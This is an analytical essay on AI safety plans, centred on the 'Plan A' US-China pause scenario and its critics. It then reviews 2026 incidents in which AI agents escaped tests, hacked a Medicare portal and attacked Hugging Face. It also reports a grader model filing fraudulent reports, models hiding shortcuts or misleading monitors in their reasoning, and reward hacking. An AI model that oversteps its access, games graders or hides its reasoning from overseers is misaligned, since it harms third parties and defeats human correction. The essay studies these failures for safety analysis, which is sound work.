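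Under the plan, companies train more capable AI from the early 2030s, up to a limit that both governments raise together. Everyone can use the resulting systems, and other countries get data centres and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. The AI Futures Project also wants companies to publish all their AI research, but not model weights, so that dozens of companies can catch up with the leaders and no single one gains control.

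This is slow only compared with the alternative. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Governments pay everybody a dividend tied to the growth of computing power. The dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

In the mid-2030s the two governments stop raising the capability ceiling, at about the level of the best human experts, and set enormous numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. Until that work succeeds, safety depends mainly on containing the AIs in guarded and closely watched data centres. The authors would pause at a lower level if AIs this capable proved too hard to contain. Researchers first use whatever honest work they can get from the AIs to make them more trustworthy, then give them the rest of the problem. Alexander expects tens of billions of researcher-years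 of effort.

He describes this stage as lasting about ten years. The scenario's full pause runs only from about 2035 to 2040, so those ten years must include the time when the ceiling is still rising.

This is the same loop Leike described for OpenAI and Yudkowsky ridiculed as having AI do the alignment homework. Plan A gives it far more time and many more outside checkers. The circularity objection still applies, because somebody has to judge whether an AI's alignment work is sound, but the judges no longer have to decide while a competitor catches up.

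Some of the work may be hard to judge even if it is done slowly. One reader pointed out that the plan seems to assume superintelligent AIs will be good at philosophy, which it needs for deciding what people should want from the future. An author agreed that this might not happen by default, called it a big concern, and wished they had thought about it more carefully. This problem is also on Wei Dai's list of those that companies are likely to overlook.

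Around 2040, once people are very sure that the AIs are aligned, governments let the AIs veto acts such as coups and nuclear launches, while people keep control of ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon after. Alexander says this last step happens quickly for the convenience of the story, and that people should give the AIs until 2100 if they want that long to be certain.

### The hidden chips

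The authors don't recommend pausing AI for a century, even if it is very dangerous, partly because of the 1.5% of chips that inspectors don't find.

If China hid those chips and used them to train the most dangerous AI it could, the hidden project would start far behind the open ones, which have much more computing power. But the pause would hold the open projects at a fixed level while the hidden one kept improving. If the pause lasted long enough, the hidden project would overtake everyone else, and its owners could break the deal from a position of strength. Alexander reports that the authors estimate this would take somewhat more than a decade. By then, the others would need an AI that they can trust to go further.

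In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's post on LessWrong, a reader asked why a hidden project would need more than ten years for work that an open race would finish in about one. An author replied that computing power is a key driver of progress. In that branch of the scenario the hidden project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, an NVIDIA chip that forecasters use as a unit. The world has about 200 million in 2029, and about half of them are doing AI research. (The half-million is only a quarter of 1% of the world's total. It would be 1.5% of China's share if China had about 33 million.)

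The hidden project therefore has about a two-hundredth of the computing power of open research. If progress were proportional to computing power, the project would need 200 years to match one year of open research. If progress rose with the square root of computing power, it would need about 14 years, and with the cube root about six. These rules are invented, and the paper's model is more complicated, but they show how much the safe length of the pause depends on the relationship between computing power and progress, which nobody knows precisely.

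The authors think the danger will shrink as detection improves. One of them wrote that by 2040 they would be very confident that no hidden project existed, thanks to lie detectors and better computer monitoring, and that somebody would very likely discover a project of that size even without these. When another reader asked why the chapter on 2037 spends so long on lie detectors, an author answered that nothing in it matters much to whether Plan A is a good idea, and gave about a two-thirds chance that AIs at the level of human experts would produce such detectors. The two answers don't quite fit together, because the hidden chips remain a reason to hurry if the detectors fail to appear.

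Agreements also break down. The START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms improve, and one reader estimated that each gets 100 to 1,000 times better per decade. At that rate, an AI that costs $1 billion to train today would cost between $1 million and $10 million in five years. At some point a university could afford to train one, and inspecting the giant data centres would no longer be enough. Alexander adds that every year of delay leaves people exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help with, which he thinks argues for waiting decades at most.

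### Why publish a plan that nobody has agreed to

Alexander gives two reasons for publishing. The first is that Plan A should serve as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes to ban data centres, or to weaken safety rules in order to beat China, people can ask where the proposal leads and whether that outcome is at least as good as Plan A's.

The comparison is fair only if Plan A is achievable. A law with a modest end point and a good chance of passing may be worth more than an excellent treaty that nobody signs. The authors invite the comparison for a different reason. They have put their own proposal to the test they want everyone to take, which is to write a detailed, believable story in which the policy succeeds. They hold that most AI policies fail this test. They quote Dwight Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything. Anthropic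 used nearly the same words in 2023 to explain why it had no detailed plan.

The second reason comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who held that real political change happens only in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then shapes what follows. In normal times, hardly any government would put its data centres within reach of a rival's missiles. After an AI caused a disaster, officials might have a few weeks to choose among the proposals that already existed.

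This answers a good part of the case for distributed effort, whose defenders ask how anyone can plan when so much is unknown. A plan held in reserve doesn't commit anyone to a forecast, and people can go on with their separate projects in the meantime. They can even use the plan to choose what to work on. A government can sign a treaty in a week, but inspection equipment takes longer to invent, so somebody has to start a year or two before the crisis. Alexander has recommended grants to organisations that are building it.

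However, a crisis may favour a plan that fits in a sentence over a careful one with a dozen supplements. A reader of the launch post argued that once voters are frightened of AI and dislike the companies, candidates will compete to propose tougher measures, and that the government taking over the AI companies "simply outflanks anything else". The reader noted that the United States once banned alcohol, and thought the legal powers for a takeover already exist. Yet the scenario has no branch in which a takeover happens.

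### Who would have to behave well

The most common complaint about Plan A is that America behaves too well in it. Alexander himself says that the United States gets extra foresight and determination and makes only good choices, while all other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when that benefits them.

This is less of a cheat than it sounds, because anyone who recommends something has to describe what happens if the listener takes the advice. But Plan A depends on the advice being followed for eleven years, through at least two presidential elections. If the chance of avoiding a ruinous decision were 90% in each of those years, the chance of avoiding one from 2029 to 2040 would be about 31%. Plan A expresses the hope that AI forecasters and advisers will improve political judgement along the way. That may help in the 2030s, but the deal has to come first.

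The same reader of the launch post thought the difficulty began even earlier. American leaders would have to believe by 2028 that superintelligence is coming and that China is the key to controlling it, but most politicians now see AI and China as separate subjects.

Actual diplomacy is far from the scenario. Five days after Plan A appeared, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argued that the talks launched after that year's summit between Presidents Trump and Xi should remain a modest exchange of technical practices. They warned against anything like arms control and wanted export controls excluded from the talks. They may be right about what the 2026 talks could achieve, and Plan A relies on a later shock to change that.

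Another reader accepted that the deal would be good for China but doubted that it would be good for China's leaders. They would govern far richer citizens but have much less power over them. The reader complained that the plan distinguishes between the interests of the president, Congress and company heads in America but treats China as a single actor. Someone replied that the leaders' alternative is to lose the race, which puts them in greater danger of losing power or even their lives. That is a decent answer if China's leaders believe superintelligence is close, but the person who gave it thought they currently treat AI as one important technology among others, as the American government does.

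Readers were also unsure whom the authors were addressing. Alexander says they moved the division of the galaxies from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement for fear of putting off policymakers in Washington. The scenario still includes lie detectors and million-dollar dividends, and an official who reads only the scenario can't easily tell which parts the policy needs. One reader thought a pause would have a better chance if the authors tried to win over the artists, writers and displaced programmers who already dislike AI and who "speak a very different language". Another wanted a list of things that people with different resources could do. The authors pointed to a page on how to help with verification and said they might write about other actions. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the plan as a "verified slowdown" spread over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, which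 is probably the version most officials will see.

### Publishing research, or destroying chips

The proposal to publish all AI research drew the sharpest technical objection. If researchers discover a much more efficient way to train AI, publishing it gives it to everyone, including people with modest hardware that no inspector is watching. People could also apply new methods to models whose weights are already public. One reader wanted the opposite policy, in which only researchers with security clearances could learn about advances, as with nuclear weapons. Another pointed out that publishing an algorithm, unlike most policies, can't be reversed.

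The authors want AI to improve mainly through more chips, which inspectors can count and governments can switch off, and as little as possible through better algorithms. They expect companies to spend less on algorithms if rivals can copy them at once. They also worry that secrecy would prevent the public from judging how dangerous AI is. A reader added that secrecy might not protect the deal anyway, because if American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of an efficient algorithm and could secretly run it.

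The argument from incentives has a weakness, because compulsory publication might speed research up. Researchers like to publish, and companies attract good ones by letting them. When an interviewer put this to Romeo Dean, one of the authors, he found it compelling and said that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. Publication also helps any hidden project, which can read everything the open ones discover. The less regulators slow algorithmic progress, the shorter the safe pause becomes.

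Another reader doubted that such regulation could slow AI progress much. In the reader's example, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training method that makes its model slightly smarter. America's regulator has 200 staff, who are also handling complaints about biased models and about a data centre in the sea that is harming fish. By the time anyone suspects that the method makes models more deceptive, European and American companies have probably copied it, and the president has other things to discuss with foreign leaders. The reader guessed that regulation would at most halve the speed of progress, and would reward whoever was most willing to bend the rules.

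This reader preferred dismantling the chip industry. Governments would destroy many of the existing chips, the factories, and the specialised machines that print the most advanced circuits. If the agreement then collapsed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild, which would leave time to negotiate another. Others in the discussion noted that Chinese engineers have spent years trying to copy one such machine and, according to press reports, had a prototype in 2025 that had not yet made a working chip.

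An author replied that this was "plausibly as good or better than Plan A", but that he wasn't sure. He was again worried about a hidden project. Under Plan A, 100,000 secret chips would give their owner little advantage because the rest of the world would have plenty of legal AI, but they might be decisive in a world without advanced chips. The reader thought that spies would probably discover such a project, that its chips would wear out in about five years, and that a secret AI would find it harder to seize power without vast data centres and robot factories to take over.

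Neither side had a calculation that settled this. The disagreement about a longer pause depends largely on whether the world would improve during it. The reader thought a century might bring the great powers as close as France and Germany are now. The authors expect agreements to decay, so they want to use the time they have.

A member of Lightcone, the group that helped produce the scenario, also preferred a longer pause or much tighter limits on chips. He wrote that he had seen better plans, but that Plan A was the best anyone had written up in such detail.

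### If AI arrives slowly

Plan A is a response to a fast takeoff. Alexander says that if AI is merely going to produce some impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and "none of this really matters one way or the other". But the plan would matter even if AI develops slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, because a treaty that freezes AI would then delay useful inventions and give two governments control over the world's computing power for no good reason.

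The trigger offers some protection against this mistake, because the scenario's president acts only after repeated shocks, which a slow takeoff might never produce. But governments sometimes overreact to a scare, and one dramatic cyberattack by an AI could happen whether takeoff is fast or slow. If takeoff is slow, a treaty that let the ceiling rise would do less damage than one that dismantled the chip industry, an advantage that Plan A could emphasize more.

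Several readers thought the economic side of the scenario was too fast, even if the AI progress wasn't. One with factory experience wrote that folding sheet metal is very hard for a machine to learn, and that building a mature robotics company would take until about 2040. Another asked what would happen if investors lost patience before AI earned enough to justify its cost. An author replied that a collapse in funding was possible but unlikely, since companies seemed close to automating AI research, and that anyone who accepts this should expect capable robots soon afterwards. Slower progress in robotics would shrink the dividend and might make the 2030s less eventful, but governments could still count chips and raise the ceiling in step.

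### If AI arrives in 2027

The opposite problem now looks more pressing. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, who all co-wrote Plan A, reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had hardly changed. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecast for AI that can replace the best human researchers up to 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform the best experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

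In Plan A, the two governments reach about that level in the mid-2030s, under a treaty they sign in 2029. On the new forecast, that level could arrive before they start negotiating, so the scenario's schedule no longer holds. If a full effort had begun the day the forecast appeared, inspection equipment that takes one or two years to prepare would be ready between late 2027 and late 2028.

The authors chose those dates because a concrete story needs dates. In July they said they wanted governments to act soon because nobody knew how much time was left. The sequence can still work with different dates, but it needs a new first step. Lifland and colleagues now call for an industry-wide pause, or at least a much slower pace, followed by the international agreement.

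A week later Dean and Larsen, who also co-wrote Plan A, described in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) how companies might let others check that they had slowed down, without waiting for a treaty. They want each company to log everything its chips do and publish the share of computing power that goes to each use. In their example, research on making AI more capable falls from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%, and serving customers takes up 51%. They admit that companies under strong pressure to cheat could get around the basic version, and estimate that extra checks would bring the error down to about 6%. That might be tolerable for a pause of some months, when a cheat has little time to get ahead, but it would be too large to rely on for ten years.

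Paul Christiano, who in 2022 put the risk of losing control of AI at about 20%, sees similar urgency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

Shorter forecasts make the deal more urgent but less likely to come in time. Ten days before the new forecast, and within four months of introducing Plan A to the public, Alexander (2026) argued in *Against SURA* that people should work as hard as they can for a global pause but keep a second plan in case it never comes. In that plan, which is close to Greenblatt's Plan C, the most careful companies agree to stop together and use a lead of perhaps two to six months to work on alignment. Alexander objected to people who want each careful company to stop immediately, whatever its rivals do, and who have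 no plan for what happens if the race continues without it.

### What is left of the charge

There is now a written plan, Plan A, that anyone can read. It has numbered years, named authors and stated reasons for most of its steps. It also largely answers Alexander's own complaint that people can't picture AI going well, because it describes a future definite enough for readers to reject. Some readers disliked that future, and one wrote that most people wouldn't want to live in such a world at any income.

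The charge that the existing plans wouldn't work is still unresolved. Plan A needs a treaty that the two governments haven't begun to negotiate and a solution to alignment that its authors hope AIs will find. They acknowledge that much of the plan is uncertain, and its dates were outdated within four months. Yudkowsky wanted a plan without gaping holes decades in advance, and he could easily find holes in this one.

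Plan A hardly affects the charge against the companies and governments. Six people at small organisations wrote it, and none of them can order a company to stop or a president to act. They make the same charge, writing that the industry "has no remotely adequate plan".

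## 2026: what experience shows about learning from failures

The case for distributed effort assumes that people will notice when an AI system fails, work out why, and fix the problem before it causes a failure they can't undo. In 2022 this was hard to check, because AI systems couldn't do much damage. By the end of 2026 there were many failures to examine.

### Four years after *AGI Ruin*

In April 2026 a LessWrong writer who isn't an alignment researcher reviewed how well the arguments in *AGI Ruin* had held up. The reviewer still agreed with most of the list but came away with a lower opinion of it, and concluded that four years of progress had matched Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's.

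The reviewer accepted that many problems of superintelligence won't show up in weaker systems, and thought Christiano had misread Yudkowsky on this. The reviewer was less convinced by item 8, the claim that useful abilities readily bring unwanted ones with them, so that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones. The reviewer answered that companies spend billions of dollars training particular skills, and that those skills improve much faster than the rest. The reviewer also thought that governments could hold off dangerous AI for more than two years if they were serious, and that the sudden jumps in ability Yudkowsky expected hadn't arrived.

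One commenter disputed the verdict on item 8. The commenter argued that companies train models hardest in programming and AI research, the skills a safety researcher would least want AI to have, while models remained poor at the conceptual work that alignment needs. The reviewer replied that companies also train models to catch cheating and to help with interpretability. That shows that AI can help with parts of safety work, but not yet with the conceptual part.

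The re-evaluation doesn't grade item 42, the charge that nobody has a plan for AI safety. The reviewer skipped the whole section on the state of the field because they had no first-hand experience of it.

It does discuss iteration, which it describes as the main safety story that AI companies tell. Each new model differs only a little from the last, so a company can apply its best current methods and then improve them with the new model's help. The methods used on GPT-5.4 only have to carry over from GPT-5.2, not from GPT-3. The reviewer allowed that this might be a false promise. Whether it is depends on how capable AI can become before the current methods stop controlling it, and the reviewer complained that *AGI Ruin* doesn't help answer that question.

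A commenter replied with a version of the argument about the first critical try, saying that danger needn't grow steadily just because ability does. Suppose there is no danger below some threshold, and AI starts 50 steps below it and moves up one step a month. For 50 months every test will show the safety methods working, but we will be able to infer little from those results about month 51.

The commenters also argued over who had predicted events better. The reviewer credited Christiano with foreseeing that companies would train AI on many short tasks, and that the first big gains in science and engineering would come from people working closely with AI tools. The post originally said that Yudkowsky was surrounded by people who had predicted AI's path "pretty precisely". One commenter called this misleading, saying it was "basically just" Christiano, who had also made mistakes and had apparently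 lost a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Another pointed out that they and others had publicly agreed with Christiano at the time. The first commenter withdrew "basically just" but maintained that nobody had been that precise. The reviewer then softened the sentence.

The same commenter reported a recent conversation in which Christiano gave only a 40% chance of a slow takeoff. By his definition, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown. If this second-hand report is accurate, the forecaster the reviewer trusts more now thinks people probably won't get even that much warning.

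In one respect the re-evaluation was published too early. The reviewer wrote that the classic failures of obedience weren't appearing in practice, and could recall only one published piece of contrary evidence, a laboratory experiment designed to produce the behaviour. In the same month, *Have we already lost* asked whether the safety community had passed the point of no return, and answered no. Three months later, several AI models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked another company.

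### The agents that got out

The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, stopped the tests, and linked the activity to the attack the next day. The attack became public on 21 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the technical reports that OpenAI and two independent research firms published in August. OpenAI called the incident a warning shot. Defenders of distributed effort hope people will handle failures in roughly this way.

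OpenAI handled others more slowly.

| What the agents did | When | When OpenAI knew | When OpenAI disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote thousands of posts on a disused German wiki | From mid-May | Some weeks before September | 5 September, after others had reported it |
| Broke into an Australian Medicare data portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September, to the agency concerned |
| Spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | October |
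| Attacked Hugging Face | July | 19–20 July | 21 July |

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian case from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried to get non-public data from one government body, failed, and then hacked into the Medicare portal. By 12 August, up to 54 days after the incident, OpenAI's security team had recorded it after searching back through billions of runs. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, using an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first saw the email the following afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

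OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He was right about OpenAI, though the longest part of the delay came before anyone at the company noticed the breach. None of these sources relates the delay to the pace of AI progress. If OpenAI's models are improving at about twice the historical rate, as METR estimates Anthropic's are, then they improved as much in the 83 days between the breach and the email as they would have in about five and a half months at the old pace.

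The wiki is the more worrying case, because OpenAI's agents were writing to it two months before the attack on Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. If somebody at OpenAI had spotted them in May, the company could have cut its test agents off from the internet before June and July, though nobody can know that it would have. The small failure did come before the larger ones, as the optimists predict, but it didn't serve as a warning because the people who could have acted on it didn't see it.

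When OpenAI did find out, it kept quiet. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company later explained that the episode was similar to ones it had already shared. That may be a good reason not to make another announcement, but outsiders can learn something from a recurring failure that they can't learn from a single case. Days later, Fortune (2026) reported new data showing that the agents' activity was more widespread than people had believed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States wouldn't cover such events, and that voluntary disclosure has its limits.

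### Whether anyone has fixed the cause

OpenAI then set up a public page of incidents, which listed 19 by mid-October. The company says it has strengthened its security, blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, improved how it grades their behaviour, and extended its monitoring (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). It also seems to have got faster at finding and disclosing incidents, since it found and published the latest one on the page within ten days of its happening on 6 October.

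Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, which could mean that the fixes worked. But OpenAI took two or three months to find several of the June cases, so in mid-October nobody could yet expect a full list for August and September.

In the latest incident, on 6 October, one of the AI models that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. In an earlier case, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, after questioning several times in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. The automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct and others incorrect. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks that graders like this may have caused the Hugging Face attack, because a grader that misses cheating rewards it and makes it more likely to happen again.

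An invented example shows how strong that effect could be. Suppose honest effort solves a very hard task 5% of the time, while cheating always produces a passable answer and the grader catches 60% of cheats. Cheating then earns the reward 40% of the time, eight times as often as honest effort, so training favours cheating even though the grader catches most of it. Developers can deduct points for each cheat they catch, but here the penalty would have to exceed 58% of the reward before honest effort earned more reward on average, and a model can also avoid the penalty by cheating less visibly.

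In July, Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing internal use of one model to build new safeguards and for describing the problem in detail. But he argued that fewer incidents wouldn't mean a model was better aligned if it still got round its restrictions whenever it could. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, he wrote that developers need to fix the training process and added, "We do not know how to do that." He cited tests by the British government's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat 7.8% of the time and OpenAI's Sol 12.6%.

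IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports a less alarming explanation from the two companies, which put much of the blame on minor operational mistakes that let agents go online and on tasks so difficult that the agents cheated. Companies can correct both. One analyst on LessWrong thought the Hugging Face attack was weak evidence about OpenAI's alignment methods, since the company hadn't disclosed what alignment training those models had received, and much better evidence of poor containment and monitoring. If the analyst is right, engineers know what to do next, but outsiders lack the facts to tell whether the underlying alignment problem is getting better or worse.

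The evidence also over-represents failures that somebody could detect. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public catalogue, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and in 25 of them the agent both overreached and deceived. The catalogue includes only deceptions that people uncovered, so it can't show how often deception works.

The incidents did change some minds. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes finding *AGI Ruin* intellectually convincing in 2022, doing little about it, and then feeling the danger as real for the first time because of the July attack. Australia set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review, and has more reason to pass the AI safety law it plans for 2027. That is fairly quick for a legislature, but 2027 is also when Lifland and colleagues expect AI to become able to replace the best human researchers.

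### A penalty that hid the problem

In October 2026, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* described a correction that went wrong at Google. During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while those it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

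Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty had worked. How badly it failed depends on what the percentages measure. If they are shares of all the shortcuts the model took, then for every 1,000 shortcuts before the error, 112 were hidden, and afterwards the model took about 540, of which nearly 200 were hidden. It would have cheated less overall but hidden more of its cheating. If they are shares of all the tasks the model attempted, hidden cheating more than tripled.

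Google gives the episode only as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The episode also supports a wider but modest inference, that a correction can remove the evidence of a fault without removing the fault. Yudkowsky had made this argument in item 27 of *AGI Ruin*, which says that training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The April re-evaluation accepted that item and added that the heads of the leading companies seemed to understand it. The penalty got in even though Google did understand it.

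Defenders of learning by trial and error can fairly point out that Google caught the mistake, measured it and told its competitors. It could do so only because it had a way to spot shortcuts without relying on the model to report them. That will be harder on tasks where people can't easily tell a shortcut from a good answer, which include much of alignment research. Readable reasoning was also the safeguard Hobbhahn most wanted companies to preserve, but OpenAI found that its Astra model's reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than before.

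### Models that may be too dangerous to release

In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

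The sources are anonymous, and we know only that there were "many" of them. Their accounts are still evidence that the people closest to the models can see a problem before the public does, but weaker evidence that they can correct it, since they say nobody has found a technical solution. Several said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and employees feared that the companies would put profit first.

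One proposal is for companies to keep their strongest models internal. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it wouldn't have prevented the Medicare break-in or the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents responsible were internal models. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Keeping models internal would also give outsiders less chance to find faults the company had missed, as the researchers who found the wiki posts did.

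Both companies say they may slow down. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases, and Anthropic said that it had postponed starting to train a recent model to improve security. Each company can take such steps alone, but their leaders have also called for broader measures. OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed his chief scientist's proposal for limits across the industry, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on pacing the most advanced AI. In September, Anthropic's alignment lead quoted the essay and wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

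On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

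The suit shows that rivals who try to coordinate late may have to deal with courts as well as with each other, and that someone could have helped by settling the legal question earlier. It is only an allegation, though, and doesn't show that a joint slowdown would be illegal.

Longtime rivals now publicly favoured some kind of limit. That was more agreement than a strict pessimist would have predicted, and some of it predated the July attack. But the leaders still hadn't announced shared terms, a date or a way to check compliance.
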